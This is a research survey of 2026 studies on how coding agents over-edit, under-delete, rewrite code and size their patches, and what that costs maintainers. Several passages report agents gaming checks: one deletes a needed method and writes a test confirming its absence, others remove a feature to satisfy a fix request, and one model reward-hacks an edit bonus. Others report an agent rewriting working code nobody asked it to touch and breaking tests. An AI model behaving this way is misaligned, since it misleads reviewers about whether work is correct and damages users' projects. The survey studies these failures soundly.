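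Agents have more difficulty removing unwanted code when it is spread across a project. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026) took current versions of 34 Python projects and restored code that the developers had deleted, keeping cases where this made working tests fail. The correct patch removes an average of 257 lines from about 16 files. GPT-6 Astra resolved 23% of the 200 tasks, the best result among seven models, although on average it deleted 76.2% of the lines it should have.

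The models deleted something in all but 2.1% of the failed runs, though they had trouble choosing what to delete. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method and added another to support it. In another, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the project still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone.

Without an explicit request for cleanup in the prompt, three models deleted 28 to 37 percentage points less of the obsolete code on a subset of 40 tasks. This resembles the Lego experiment, where mentioning removal made participants think of it. An agent asked only to restore the failing tests may also have reasonably decided that general cleanup was outside its job. CanItDelete's tasks already include a request for deletion, which may be why further instructions to delete had little effect there.

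Agents asked to remove logging code, the statements that record what a program is doing, also choose different statements than developers do. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026), agents in eight set-ups tried to remove only 51.8% to 65.8% of the statements that developers had removed, and often removed statements that developers had not.

### Repeated requests to refactor

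Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so it should give an agent as much reason to remove code as to add it. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues) tested Codex and Claude Code on 50 short Java programs that implement standard algorithms and 10 larger, highly graded student projects. A language model playing the user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row on each one, without saying what to refactor or why. Across five models, only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

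Most of the improvement in automated quality measures came in the first turn. Later turns mainly added code and made classes more dependent on each other.

On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42.1 classes, methods and similar elements and deleted 6.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added 16.9 and deleted 4.1, and GPT-5.4 added 47.9 and deleted 16.4.

They also counted two opposite kinds of refactoring. Extraction moves code into a new function or class, and inlining replaces a call to a function with the function's own code.

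| Model | Short programs: extractions | Short programs: inlinings | Student projects: extractions | Student projects: inlinings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.3 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 27.5 | 0.5 |

Opus added 42.1 elements per program but made relatively few extractions, so most of the additions were apparently new code rather than existing code that had been moved.

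This experiment cannot separate a preference for adding code from obedience to the user. The simulated user, which Jiang and colleagues call "semi-adversarial", kept making requests no matter how the agent replied. On the short programs, Opus first left the code alone after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model. But as the requests continued, it went on to change 6.69 times as many lines as the original program contained.

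The choice of programs also favours growth, because a clean file with three methods has little to delete or inline, while an agent can keep adding methods indefinitely. No human programmers did the same task, so it is unclear whether people under the same pressure would have kept the code smaller. The results apply more to long sessions with a vague request than to an agent fixing one bug.

### Deleted lines in accepted fixes

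In real projects, the pull requests that maintainers accept from coding agents contain a larger share of deletions than the ones they reject. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged pull requests and 15% in rejected ones. The difference also appeared among pull requests by the same agent and among those within the same project.

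The deletions may not be why maintainers accepted the fixes. Of the rejections, 61% had no stated reason, and the share of fixes merged rose from 33% to 84% with the project's record of accepting other pull requests from agents. Replacing slow code may also be a better repair than building around it, in which case the deletions would be a sign of quality rather than the cause of acceptance.

### When agents delete too readily

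Agents sometimes remove a lot of working code that nobody asked them to touch. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, in which developers record a project's conventions for agents to follow. These files often go out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file specifies one convention and all the code uses another, for example `print` instead of `logging`. They asked two agents to add a feature and did not mention conventions.

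Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests failed in 17. In one project, the agent replaced named column types with plain text values, so the tests could no longer load the types they needed.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, never rewrote existing code, but it followed the outdated file in 86.4% of its choices for the new code, even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Xu and Wu attribute this to the file reaching the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. When they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents, and the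 rewrites stopped.

Codex replaced the lines it removed, so its rewrites do not show a preference for less code. By contrast, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes agents that were told to fix any problems a pull request had introduced and, when they worked alone, often removed the new feature altogether. This follows the instruction literally, just as Kali passed tests by disabling whatever they checked. An automatic check for deletions made the agents keep the feature and repair it, but raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%.

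These cases are evidence against a general reluctance among agents to delete code. Agents seem to remove code readily when the instruction implies it or when removal is the quickest way to finish. They leave old code in place when the task can succeed without touching it, as is usual for bug fixes evaluated only by tests.

### Reverting a faulty change

There is little direct evidence on reverting. None of these studies tests whether an agent undoes the latest commit when it introduced a fault or writes a further fix on top. Goel and colleagues wrote a "revert-on-reject" prompt but did not run it.

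The closest experiments only partly test whether agents will undo a faulty addition. The correct patch in *RepoClean* undoes an insertion, but the benchmark erases the project's history, so an agent has no commit to find or revert. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, some agents in effect reverted a new feature by removing all of it, but that was the wrong repair. During the repeated refactoring, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 elements per short program that it had added in earlier turns, and GPT-5.5 deleted 1.5. Agents can therefore remove their own work, but in that experiment they did so because the user kept asking for changes, not in response to a fault. In FixedBench, agents mostly left another model's failed patch in place.

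A proper test would keep the commit history and include two kinds of task. In some tasks, nothing would depend on the faulty commit, so reverting it would be the right fix. In others, later work would rely on part of that commit, so the agent would have to repair it instead. Without the second kind, an agent that always reverted the latest commit would get a perfect score.

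## Causes in training and in the way agents work

Agents may leave unneeded code in a patch because they don't clean up after debugging. An agent adds a debugging message or tries out a change, finds the real fix, and doesn't remove the experiment. Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that debugging steps would account for at least 40% of the unneeded pieces in agents' patches. If the share was below 15%, they would drop this explanation and look for causes in training.

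### Where in a run the unneeded code appears

They replayed each run's edits in order and attributed each line of the final patch to the step that last changed it. They then sorted the steps by purpose using two simple rules and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The table covers code on SWE-bench Verified.

| Purpose of the step | Needed pieces | Unneeded pieces | Unneeded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | 9,799 | 3,315 | 25% |
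| Revise the fix | 1,074 | 438 | 29% |
| Test a hypothesis, for example by printing values | 182 | 120 | 40% |
| Reproduce the bug | 76 | 33 | 30% |
| Clean up | 71 | 79 | 53% |

Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded pieces of code (3.9%) in debugging steps, meaning those spent exploring, reproducing or testing a hypothesis. They wrote 83% of the unneeded code in the steps that produced the fix, but they also wrote 87% of the needed code in those steps. Code from debugging is often unneeded, but very little of it remains in a finished patch, so the date-reading example, with its forgotten debugging message, is not typical.

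The result depends on counting only code and leaving out tests. The registered prediction included tests, and with them debugging steps account for 25.7% of the unneeded pieces, which is between the two thresholds. Nearly all of those pieces (4,676 of 4,898) are in test files, mostly regression tests that the agent wrote before the fix. Goel and colleagues disclose that they switched to counting code alone, which seems reasonable because a test written early is not left over from debugging.

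The labels are a weaker point. A second model agreed with 84.4% of them in a sample of 10,000 steps, but no person checked any. The labels also count a debugging edit as part of the fix if the agent later reworked it. They could miss some leftovers, but hardly enough to raise 3.9% to 40%. So agents write most of their unneeded code while writing the fix, which makes training a more likely cause than careless cleanup.

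### Rewards that check only the tests

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The invented example below compares two rewards for four attempts at one bug. The first reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The second, used by Zhu and colleagues, gives a passing repair 0.1 minus its excess edit distance and a failed repair −0.2.

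| Attempt | Excess | Tests only: reward | Tests only: relative to average | With edit penalty: reward | With edit penalty: relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Fix plus an input check | 0.1 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Working rewrite | 0.4 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Failed repair | – | 0 | −0.75 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

When the training reward depends only on passing tests, extra code isn't penalized. Patches would grow under that reward only if extra code also made passing more likely, for instance because an additional check happens to cover a case in the hidden tests.

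Zhu and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on 4,141 damaged programs and tested it on kinds of damage absent from the training data.

| Reward | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

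The reward affects patch size, because the model rewarded only for passing tests over-edits almost four times as much as the one trained on the full reward. This comparison doesn't show whether tests-only training made over-editing worse, which would require the untrained model's score on the same test.

Zhu and colleagues' untrained score of 0.089 comes from a separate experiment in which every program had exactly one planted fault, so comparing it with 0.189 doesn't show that training on tests doubled the problem. Scores seem to run about twice as high in the main experiment, where the full reward leads to an excess of 0.050, compared with 0.024 in the one-fault experiment. If the untrained model's score scales in the same way, it would be about 0.185 in the main experiment, almost the same as after tests-only training.

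Another of their results supports this estimate. They trained the model with the full reward but adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The excess was 0.166 with the smallest set and fell as the set grew. Since this training reduces the excess, the untrained model probably started at 0.166 or higher. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that tests-only training changed over-editing little.

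*PreciseCoder* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from an analysis of how models change during reinforcement learning, identifying rewards that use only unit tests as the root cause of over-editing and of needless changes to correct programs. If over-editing rises during such training, that would provide the evidence missing from Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

"Root cause" still seems too strong for commercial models. When Zhu and colleagues tested models without reasoning, the average excess fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models show no clear trend, with 0.310 for GPT-4.1, 0.397 for GPT-5 and 0.299 for GPT-5.5. AI companies have presumably used more reinforcement learning on code over this period, so if it always increased over-editing, the newer models should be worse. However, Anthropic may have found a way to discourage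 large edits.

A reward can also directly favour extra edits. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model propose good changes in several places at once. The developers added 0.1 to a response's score for two edits and 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. The bonus made the results worse. The developers attributed this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule without doing what its designers intended, and recommended removing such bonuses.

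### Training tasks that always need a patch

An empty patch always fails on tasks built like those in SWE-bench, so a model trained only on such tasks is never rewarded for leaving the code alone. ETH's SRI Lab argues that this is why agents edit code that somebody has already fixed.

The lab did not test this by training a model, and one of its observations fits the argument poorly. Models with a lot of training on such tasks should presumably do well on SWE-bench and rarely abstain. But abstention rates followed scores on BullshitBench, which measures whether a model pushes back against nonsensical requests, rather than scores on SWE-bench. A learned habit of always patching also does not explain why agents in FixedBench usually left another model's faulty patch in place.

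A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with and one without some tasks where the right answer is no change. When Luo and colleagues trained a model to shorten finished patches, they included 328 examples in which the input and the target were identical, so that the model would not trim patches that were already concise. They did not train a version without these examples, so the effect of the examples is unknown.

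### Preference training for compliance and thoroughness

Preference training could encourage unneeded edits in two ways. If the people who rate answers favour code that handles missing values and malformed input, the model will learn to add such handling unasked. If they dislike hearing that a bug report is mistaken, the model will learn to find something to fix. The link between abstention and BullshitBench scores fits the second possibility.

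The first fits Zhu and colleagues' description of models' default behavior, which is closer to producing a robust solution than to finding the smallest patch. Asking models to keep the original code reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so they can make smaller edits than they usually do.

But raters might also teach agents to make smaller edits, because the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the smaller patch easier to review, and training on that judgement should favour smaller patches. The effect must depend on who the raters are, what they are asked, and whether they will have to maintain the code. None of the studies discussed here compares the same model's patches before and after ordinary preference training, so the idea that such training makes agents expand scope remains a plausible guess.

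### Rewriting may be easier than repairing

A model must work out how someone else's code is meant to function and where it goes wrong in order to repair it, but it can write a new solution from the problem description alone. If writing a new solution is easier, a model might replace code that it could have corrected.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared the two tasks. They collected about 3,000 submissions by seven users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and matched failed attempts with the same person's later, accepted solution. To exclude cases where the person had started again, they kept only pairs in which the two programs were at least 60% similar. Similarity here is

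$$\text{sim}=\frac{\text{lines kept}}{\text{lines kept}+\text{lines deleted}+\text{lines added}}$$

One prompt asked the model to fix the failed attempt with as few changed lines as possible. Another gave it only the problem and asked for a solution. The last column of the table shows the similarity of GPT-5.1's fix to the failed attempt, divided by the similarity of the person's fix to the same attempt. A value below 1 means the model kept less of the failed attempt than the person did.

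| Similarity of the person's fix | GPT-5 nano: fixed | GPT-5 nano: solved from scratch | GPT-5.1: fixed | GPT-5.1: solved from scratch | GPT-5.1: code kept relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 80% | 87% | 83% | 97% | 1.02 |
| 70–80% | 83% | 89% | 91% | 97% | 0.94 |
| 80–90% | 74% | 92% | 86% | 98% | 0.87 |
| 90–100% | 73% | 90% | 95% | 93% | 0.83 |

Starting from scratch was usually more successful than fixing the failed attempt, even when that attempt was close to a correct program. The advantage may be smaller on other code. Contest problems come with a full specification, while a function in a real project seldom has a description complete enough to rebuild it from. Models have probably also seen many of these contest problems in training, as Stoica and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, the fixing prompt forbids a rewrite, which makes the task harder.

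The last row of the table is a problem for this explanation. On the most local bugs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better at fixing than at starting again, yet it kept the least code relative to the person on these bugs. In a 50-line program where the person replaced one line, a value of 0.83 corresponds to replacing five or six. So the model over-edited here even though rewriting gave it no advantage. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern for errors in slices, where models repaired most of the errors but made their largest edits. They suggest that a one-token error can look like a sign of a deeper problem, such as a missing check or unsafe indexing, and so make the whole function seem suspect.

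Pressing the model harder to preserve code led it to fix fewer bugs. Stoica and colleagues used a program to refine the fixing prompt. On the most local bugs, the refined prompt raised GPT-5.1's value from 0.83 to 0.93, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 95% to 90%.

Models also seem to make more edits when another model wrote the code. In *CROCODIL* (2026), which uses Rust pull requests with code written by different models, four open models edited other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings. This may be because a model drifts towards the code it would have written itself, which takes fewer changes when it wrote the original. Because the requested change stays the same while the author varies, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between unrelated systems. The study does not cover human-written code, and the effect may differ in other languages, such as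 Python.

### Repeated revision and the choice of context

An agent that revises its patch after each failed test may add a new attempt without removing the previous one, and an agent that sees more of the project may find more to change. Luo and colleagues looked for such patterns in the 28 systems whose patches they had measured, and classified each system's design from its papers and code.

| Design of the system | Average excess in lines changed, relative to developers |
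|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | +406% |
| Does not revise repeatedly | +96% |
| Context organised by the structure of the code | +73% |
| Context selected during the run | +106% |
| Whole repository as context | +221% |
| Fixed window of lines as context | +300% |
| Prompt asks explicitly for a minimal patch | +209% |
| Prompt only implies a small patch | +50% |
| Prompt does not mention size | +191% |

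The difference in patch size between systems that revise repeatedly and those that don't is statistically significant but much smaller than the averages suggest. The effect size Luo and colleagues report means that a randomly chosen patch from a revising system is larger than one from a non-revising system about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. Patch sizes in the two groups overlap heavily, and a minority of very large patches probably accounts for much of the gap between the averages.

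Systems that show the model a fixed window of code wrote the largest patches on average, even though a window contains less code than the whole repository. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that more context leads to larger edits. They fit better with Luo and colleagues' other suggestion that organising the context around the relevant code keeps edits local. A system's patch format made almost no difference.

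Luo and colleagues treat all these results as associations. The systems also differ in their models, prompts and tools. A developer may have added a request for minimal patches because the system was writing large ones.

Goel and colleagues' tracing is a useful check because it follows revisions within one harness. The agent wrote 10% of all code pieces and 11% of the unneeded ones in steps that revised a fix, so revision added only slightly more than its share. In 3,031 runs, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed, but the number of code pieces grew by only 2% after that point. Repeated revision therefore does not seem to be a major source of unneeded code in that harness. The two studies may disagree partly because Luo and colleagues also count tests and reproduction scripts, which an agent has more reason to write if it keeps testing its work.

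### Model size, reasoning and success rate

Larger models do not always over-edit less, which suggests that a lack of skill does not fully explain over-editing. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Success rates generally rose with size, but excess editing in working repairs did not fall steadily. It rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models repaired too few programs for their scores to be very informative.

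Stoica and colleagues found that stronger models preserved more code. On the most local bugs, GPT-5 nano scored 0.64 relative to the person, GPT-5 mini 0.72 and GPT-5.1 0.83. However, the researchers told the models to make small edits, so the stronger models may have preserved more code because they follow instructions better.

Reasoning helps a model find the fault, but its effect on the size of the edit is small and inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues found that switching it on lowered the average excess slightly for Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.101 to 0.094) and Grok 4.3 (from 0.115 to 0.097), left GPT-5.5 at 0.299, and raised GPT-5.4 from 0.327 to 0.395. In Stoica and colleagues' study, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's success on the most local bugs from 63% to 95%, while the measure of code kept rose only from 0.76 to 0.83.

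Whether more successful agents expand scope more depends on how expansion is measured. Luo and colleagues found that patches from the 12 highest-ranked systems were on average 223% larger than the project developers' own, compared with 118% for the 12 lowest-ranked. They conclude that the features that make an agent capable also make its patches larger. Goel and colleagues measured unneeded code and found that it was barely related to success rate on the same benchmark, though it increased with success rate on DeepSWE. Models with similar success rates can also differ. Of the 39 pairs of models whose success rates on SWE-bench Verified were within three points of each other, 19 differed clearly in how much unneeded code they wrote. Training choices are a likely reason, though few model developers publish enough detail to check.

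### How the causes rank

Experiments that change one factor and measure the resulting edits are the strongest evidence here, followed by comparisons across existing systems, and then by arguments that haven't been directly tested.

| Proposed cause, best supported first | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that ignore patch size | Changing the reward changed the excess almost fourfold, and *PreciseCoder* blames tests-only rewards | Tests-only training may preserve over-editing rather than create it |
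| Code in another model's style | Models edited other models' code more in 14 of 16 pairings | Covers only Rust and code that models wrote |
| Rewriting is easier than repairing | Models usually solved more problems from scratch | Over-editing persists where repairing is as easy |
| Repeated revision and poorly organised context | Larger patches across 28 systems | A correlation, and tracing attributes little unneeded code to revision |
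| Training tasks that always need a patch | The reward for an empty patch is always zero | Nobody has varied the tasks, and abstention does not follow coding skill |
| Preference training | Abstention follows willingness to push back | No comparison before and after training |
| Lack of capability | Stronger models kept more code in one study | Size, reasoning and success rate have no consistent effect |
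| Leftover debugging | Code from debugging steps is often unneeded | It makes up only 3.9% of unneeded code |

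## What patches that are too large or too small cost

Patches that are too large take longer to review and are more likely to conflict with other people's changes. A patch that is too small may pass its tests but cause trouble later, when somebody builds on the code it left unfixed. Researchers have looked for both kinds of harm and have found it easier to demonstrate the harm from patches that do too little.

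### What maintainers reject

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified provides the most direct evidence on what reviewers object to. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that five models wrote for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

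The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR counts 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas people can usually revise a pull request after feedback.

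The maintainers chose one of three reasons for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. No category covered only unneeded changes. A maintainer could file them under poor quality, or under breakage if the patch damaged something it had no reason to touch. The study therefore doesn't show how many rejections were due to unneeded changes. METR also deleted stray debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore the projects' testing requirements, so the maintainers' complaints are mostly about the code itself.

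One comparison between models suggests that excess changes contributed to lower code quality. GPT-5 did clearly worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and its average excess was among the largest when Zhu and colleagues measured repairs of planted bugs.

Studies of real pull requests separate the reasons better. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests by coding agents and assigned one main reason for rejection to each of the 562 that were still online. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) did the same for a smaller sample that included 30 unmerged pull requests. Both samples come from the same collection of 33,596 pull requests in popular GitHub projects.

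| Main reason | Ehsani and colleagues | Nachuma and Zibran |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted or excessive change | 24 (4%) | At most 4 (13%) |
| Broken, incorrect or incomplete code | 133 (24%) | 9 (30%) |
| Duplicate, or closed without human review | 370 (66%) | – |
| Other, such as a disagreement about design | 35 (6%) | 17 (57%) |

Maintainers rejected far more pull requests for broken or unfinished code than for excess. The 24 rejected for excess include some features that the project did not want at any size. One reviewer complained directly about size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

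Giving each pull request a single reason probably understates the harm done by unneeded changes, though. An unneeded edit can make the tests fail, and a maintainer may never open a pull request that looks too long to read. The 4% is best read as the share of cases in which somebody said the change was unwanted.

Research limited to bug fixes also points to faulty or unfinished work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 306 rejected fixes and lists poor implementation as the second major theme. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 fixes and often links non-merging to failing tests or incomplete repairs.

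### Review time, conflicts and defects

Larger pull requests are somewhat less likely to be merged. If you pick one merged and one unmerged pull request at random from Ehsani and colleagues' data, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. It has more failing automatic checks 62% of the time. Ehsani and colleagues write that each extra line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but the coefficient they report implies a drop of only about 0.3% per thousand lines.

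Nachuma and Zibran found that larger changes still did worse after controlling for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone reviewed it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Destefanis and colleagues found larger changes were associated with worse outcomes for every agent they studied. But hard tasks tend to produce both long patches and failures, so size may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. These studies also count all changed lines, whether or not they were needed.

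The effect on review time is less clear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests sooner than people's, but the overall difference is negligible. Time to merge is also a poor measure of a reviewer's effort. In Nachuma and Zibran's data, the median decision took less than an hour for OpenAI Codex's pull requests and 13 hours for Copilot's, but a quick decision may mean that nobody read the code closely. Goel and colleagues cite better evidence from research on human-written code, in which larger changes took longer to review and size predicted defects.

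Large patches also cause more merge conflicts. A conflict arises when two people change the same lines and the version-control software cannot combine their work, so somebody has to do it by hand. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by agents, and 27.7% produced a conflict. The rate was 9.9% in the group with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. The sample contains only pull requests that were open or closed without merging, so these rates are probably too high for agents' work in general. The rise with size is easier to believe, because a patch that changes more lines is more likely to overlap with someone else's.

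*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents with SonarQube, a tool that scans code for likely faults and poor structure. Some agents introduced many more problems than others, but most of the difference disappeared when problems were counted per line changed. So the number of new problems seems to grow roughly with the size of the patch. For example, at an invented rate of one problem per 60 lines, a one-line fix would rarely add any, while a 60-line rewrite of the same function would add one on average. Most of the problems were structural weaknesses that make code harder to maintain. Outright bugs were less frequent, though often severe.

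### What an unfinished repair costs later

Most benchmarks start every task from the developers' code, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier changes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of doing so in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and turned each change into a task with hidden tests. An agent attempted every later task twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The task, agent and tests stayed the same, so apart from chance, any difference in results reflects the starting code.

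Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems with two models each, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 1,996 pairs of attempts. All ten combinations solved fewer later tasks when they started from their own code, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. On the first task, where both starting points are identical, the attempts in the own-code group did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the later loss.

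The loss grows to 14.0 points if the tests for all earlier tasks must pass as well. The table uses this stricter standard.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

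In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code already failed an earlier test. Part of the gap in that row comes from how success is defined, since the agent gets credit only if it also repairs faults nobody told it about. But its success rate on the new task alone was also 7.6 points lower on the same pairs. Where the code passed the earlier tests, the agent had no measurable disadvantage.

Some of these failures have causes other than overly narrow changes. In 28% of the cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, and in others its change was wrong. One agent had to add a way to read a patch from text, and its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines. The next task required similar behaviour in another function. The agent found its earlier code, copied the faulty approach and failed again, although it had solved the same task when starting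 from the developers' version.

### The xrange case

A repair can also pass its tests and still be too narrow. An example from Pan and colleagues involves parse_crontab, a Python library for reading the schedules of recurring jobs. Its code used `xrange`, a Python 2 function for counting through a range of numbers. Python 3 has no function of that name, but its `range` does the same job. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to make the library's `CronTab` work under Python 3. In simplified form, the two solutions were:

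```python
# Developers: define the old name once, for the whole module
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range

# Agent: replace the old name only inside the function next()
for i in range(6):      # was xrange(6)
    ...
```

The developers also defined the accepted number types once for the whole module, while the agent wrote them out where `next()` needed them. Both solutions passed the tests for this task and the one after it.

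Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` and the shared list of number types. In the third task, the agent had to make the code accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, as in "fri-sun". It succeeded when it started from the developers' version. When it started from its own version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because code unrelated to weekdays used the missing names.

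The agent's repair would pass a check for excess, because it was short and confined to the lines that the tests exercised. The developers' repair was also only a few lines long, but it covered the whole module, including code that nobody had written yet.

The case is a little unfair to the agent. The developers used `xrange` in the later code because their version of the module defined it. If the project had adopted the agent's repair, they would probably have hit the error straight away and written `range` instead. The result would then have been an interruption and a second repair, not a broken feature.

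Reviewers sometimes widen a patch. Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change. The search found them in 6.5% of comments, though it missed many references. Contributors later changed the named files 11.7 times as often as other files in the same directory, but this doesn't prove that the comments prompted the changes. Comments on people's pull requests follow a similar pattern, so agents aren't alone in needing such pointers.

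### Does excess code make later work harder?

Pan and colleagues also looked for harm from large patches, using only cases where the agent's code passed all earlier tests. The number of lines an agent had changed beyond the developers' patch did not predict failure on the next task. However, only 36 tasks in this group succeeded when the agent started from the developers' code and failed when it started from an agent's. With so few cases, the estimate is consistent with a typical difference in the number of extra lines roughly halving the odds of failure, more than doubling them, or anything in between. Agents also did the later tasks, and they may tolerate clutter better than a person who has to read the code.

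The agent's earlier edits sometimes helped with the next task. When it had already changed functions that the task would involve, it was more likely to succeed at a task it had failed when starting from the developers' code, and it used fewer tokens. But Pan and colleagues identified those functions from the developers' next patch, which an agent cannot see in advance, so an agent that edited more code in the hope of helping future work would be guessing.

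### Tests are extra work with a measurable value

Most of the extra edits in agents' bug fixes are tests, which are also the extra edits with the clearest benefit. In Goel and colleagues' experiment with planted bugs, the agents' tests caught more bugs than the existing tests, partly because the existing tests weren't written for the new code. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed, which is stronger evidence that they are useful.

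The tests that the agent added protect unneeded code less than code that the fix needed. They caught 73.2% of the bugs planted in the needed code, but only 31.2% of those planted in the unneeded code.

Agents also wrote most of their tests after the fix, and few runs show a test failing on the old code and then passing on the new. Without that check, a test may not detect the original bug. It can even require incorrect behavior. For example, the agent that lost the line endings could easily have written a test that expected text without them.

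Nachuma and Zibran found no significant link between changing test files and getting a pull request merged, so maintainers do not seem to reward added tests by themselves. Reviewers may care more about the fix, or they may have learned not to trust tests that merely confirm it.

### As wide as the fault

A maintainer has reason to want a patch to fix the fault everywhere it occurs and change nothing else. An off-by-one error may need only a one-line change. In parse_crontab, the fault was the module's dependence on names that Python 3 lacks, so a repair confined to one function was too narrow even though the tests passed. Before accepting a short patch, a reviewer can search the project for the same mistake elsewhere.

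Edits that aren't needed to fix the fault require a separate justification. They take time to read, can conflict with other work, and introduce some new problems, and nobody can tell in advance which of them will help a later task. If an agent notices a different fault, it can report it and let the maintainer decide whether to open a separate pull request.

Tests should be judged separately from the rest of a patch, because a limit on total patch size would discourage the most useful extra work that agents do. A good test fails on the old code, passes on the repaired code and checks behaviour that the project wants. A maintainer can confirm the first two by running the test on both versions, and only the third requires knowledge of the project.

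## Reducing unneeded edits by instruction, training and pruning

The easiest way to get a smaller patch is to ask for one. Zhu and colleagues ended their standard prompt with "Fix and complete my function." They then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to that sentence and reran every task with the same models, programs and tests.

Across the 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131. For a 100-token function with one wrong token, this means about 15 unneeded tokens instead of about 25. Added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the share of tasks passed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

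The instruction reduced over-editing most in the models that over-edited most. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's over-editing score fell from 0.299 to 0.159. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.395 to 0.226, and its pass rate rose from 72.3% to 81.0%, so some of its rewriting had probably been breaking code. Claude Opus 4.7 already over-edited little, and its score fell from 0.075 to 0.059. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.4 over-edited three times as much as Opus did without it. The instruction didn't raise the pass rate in ten of the 50 combinations, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

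The exact words matter less than how strict they are. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen3-14B, a small open model:

| Instruction | Tasks passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
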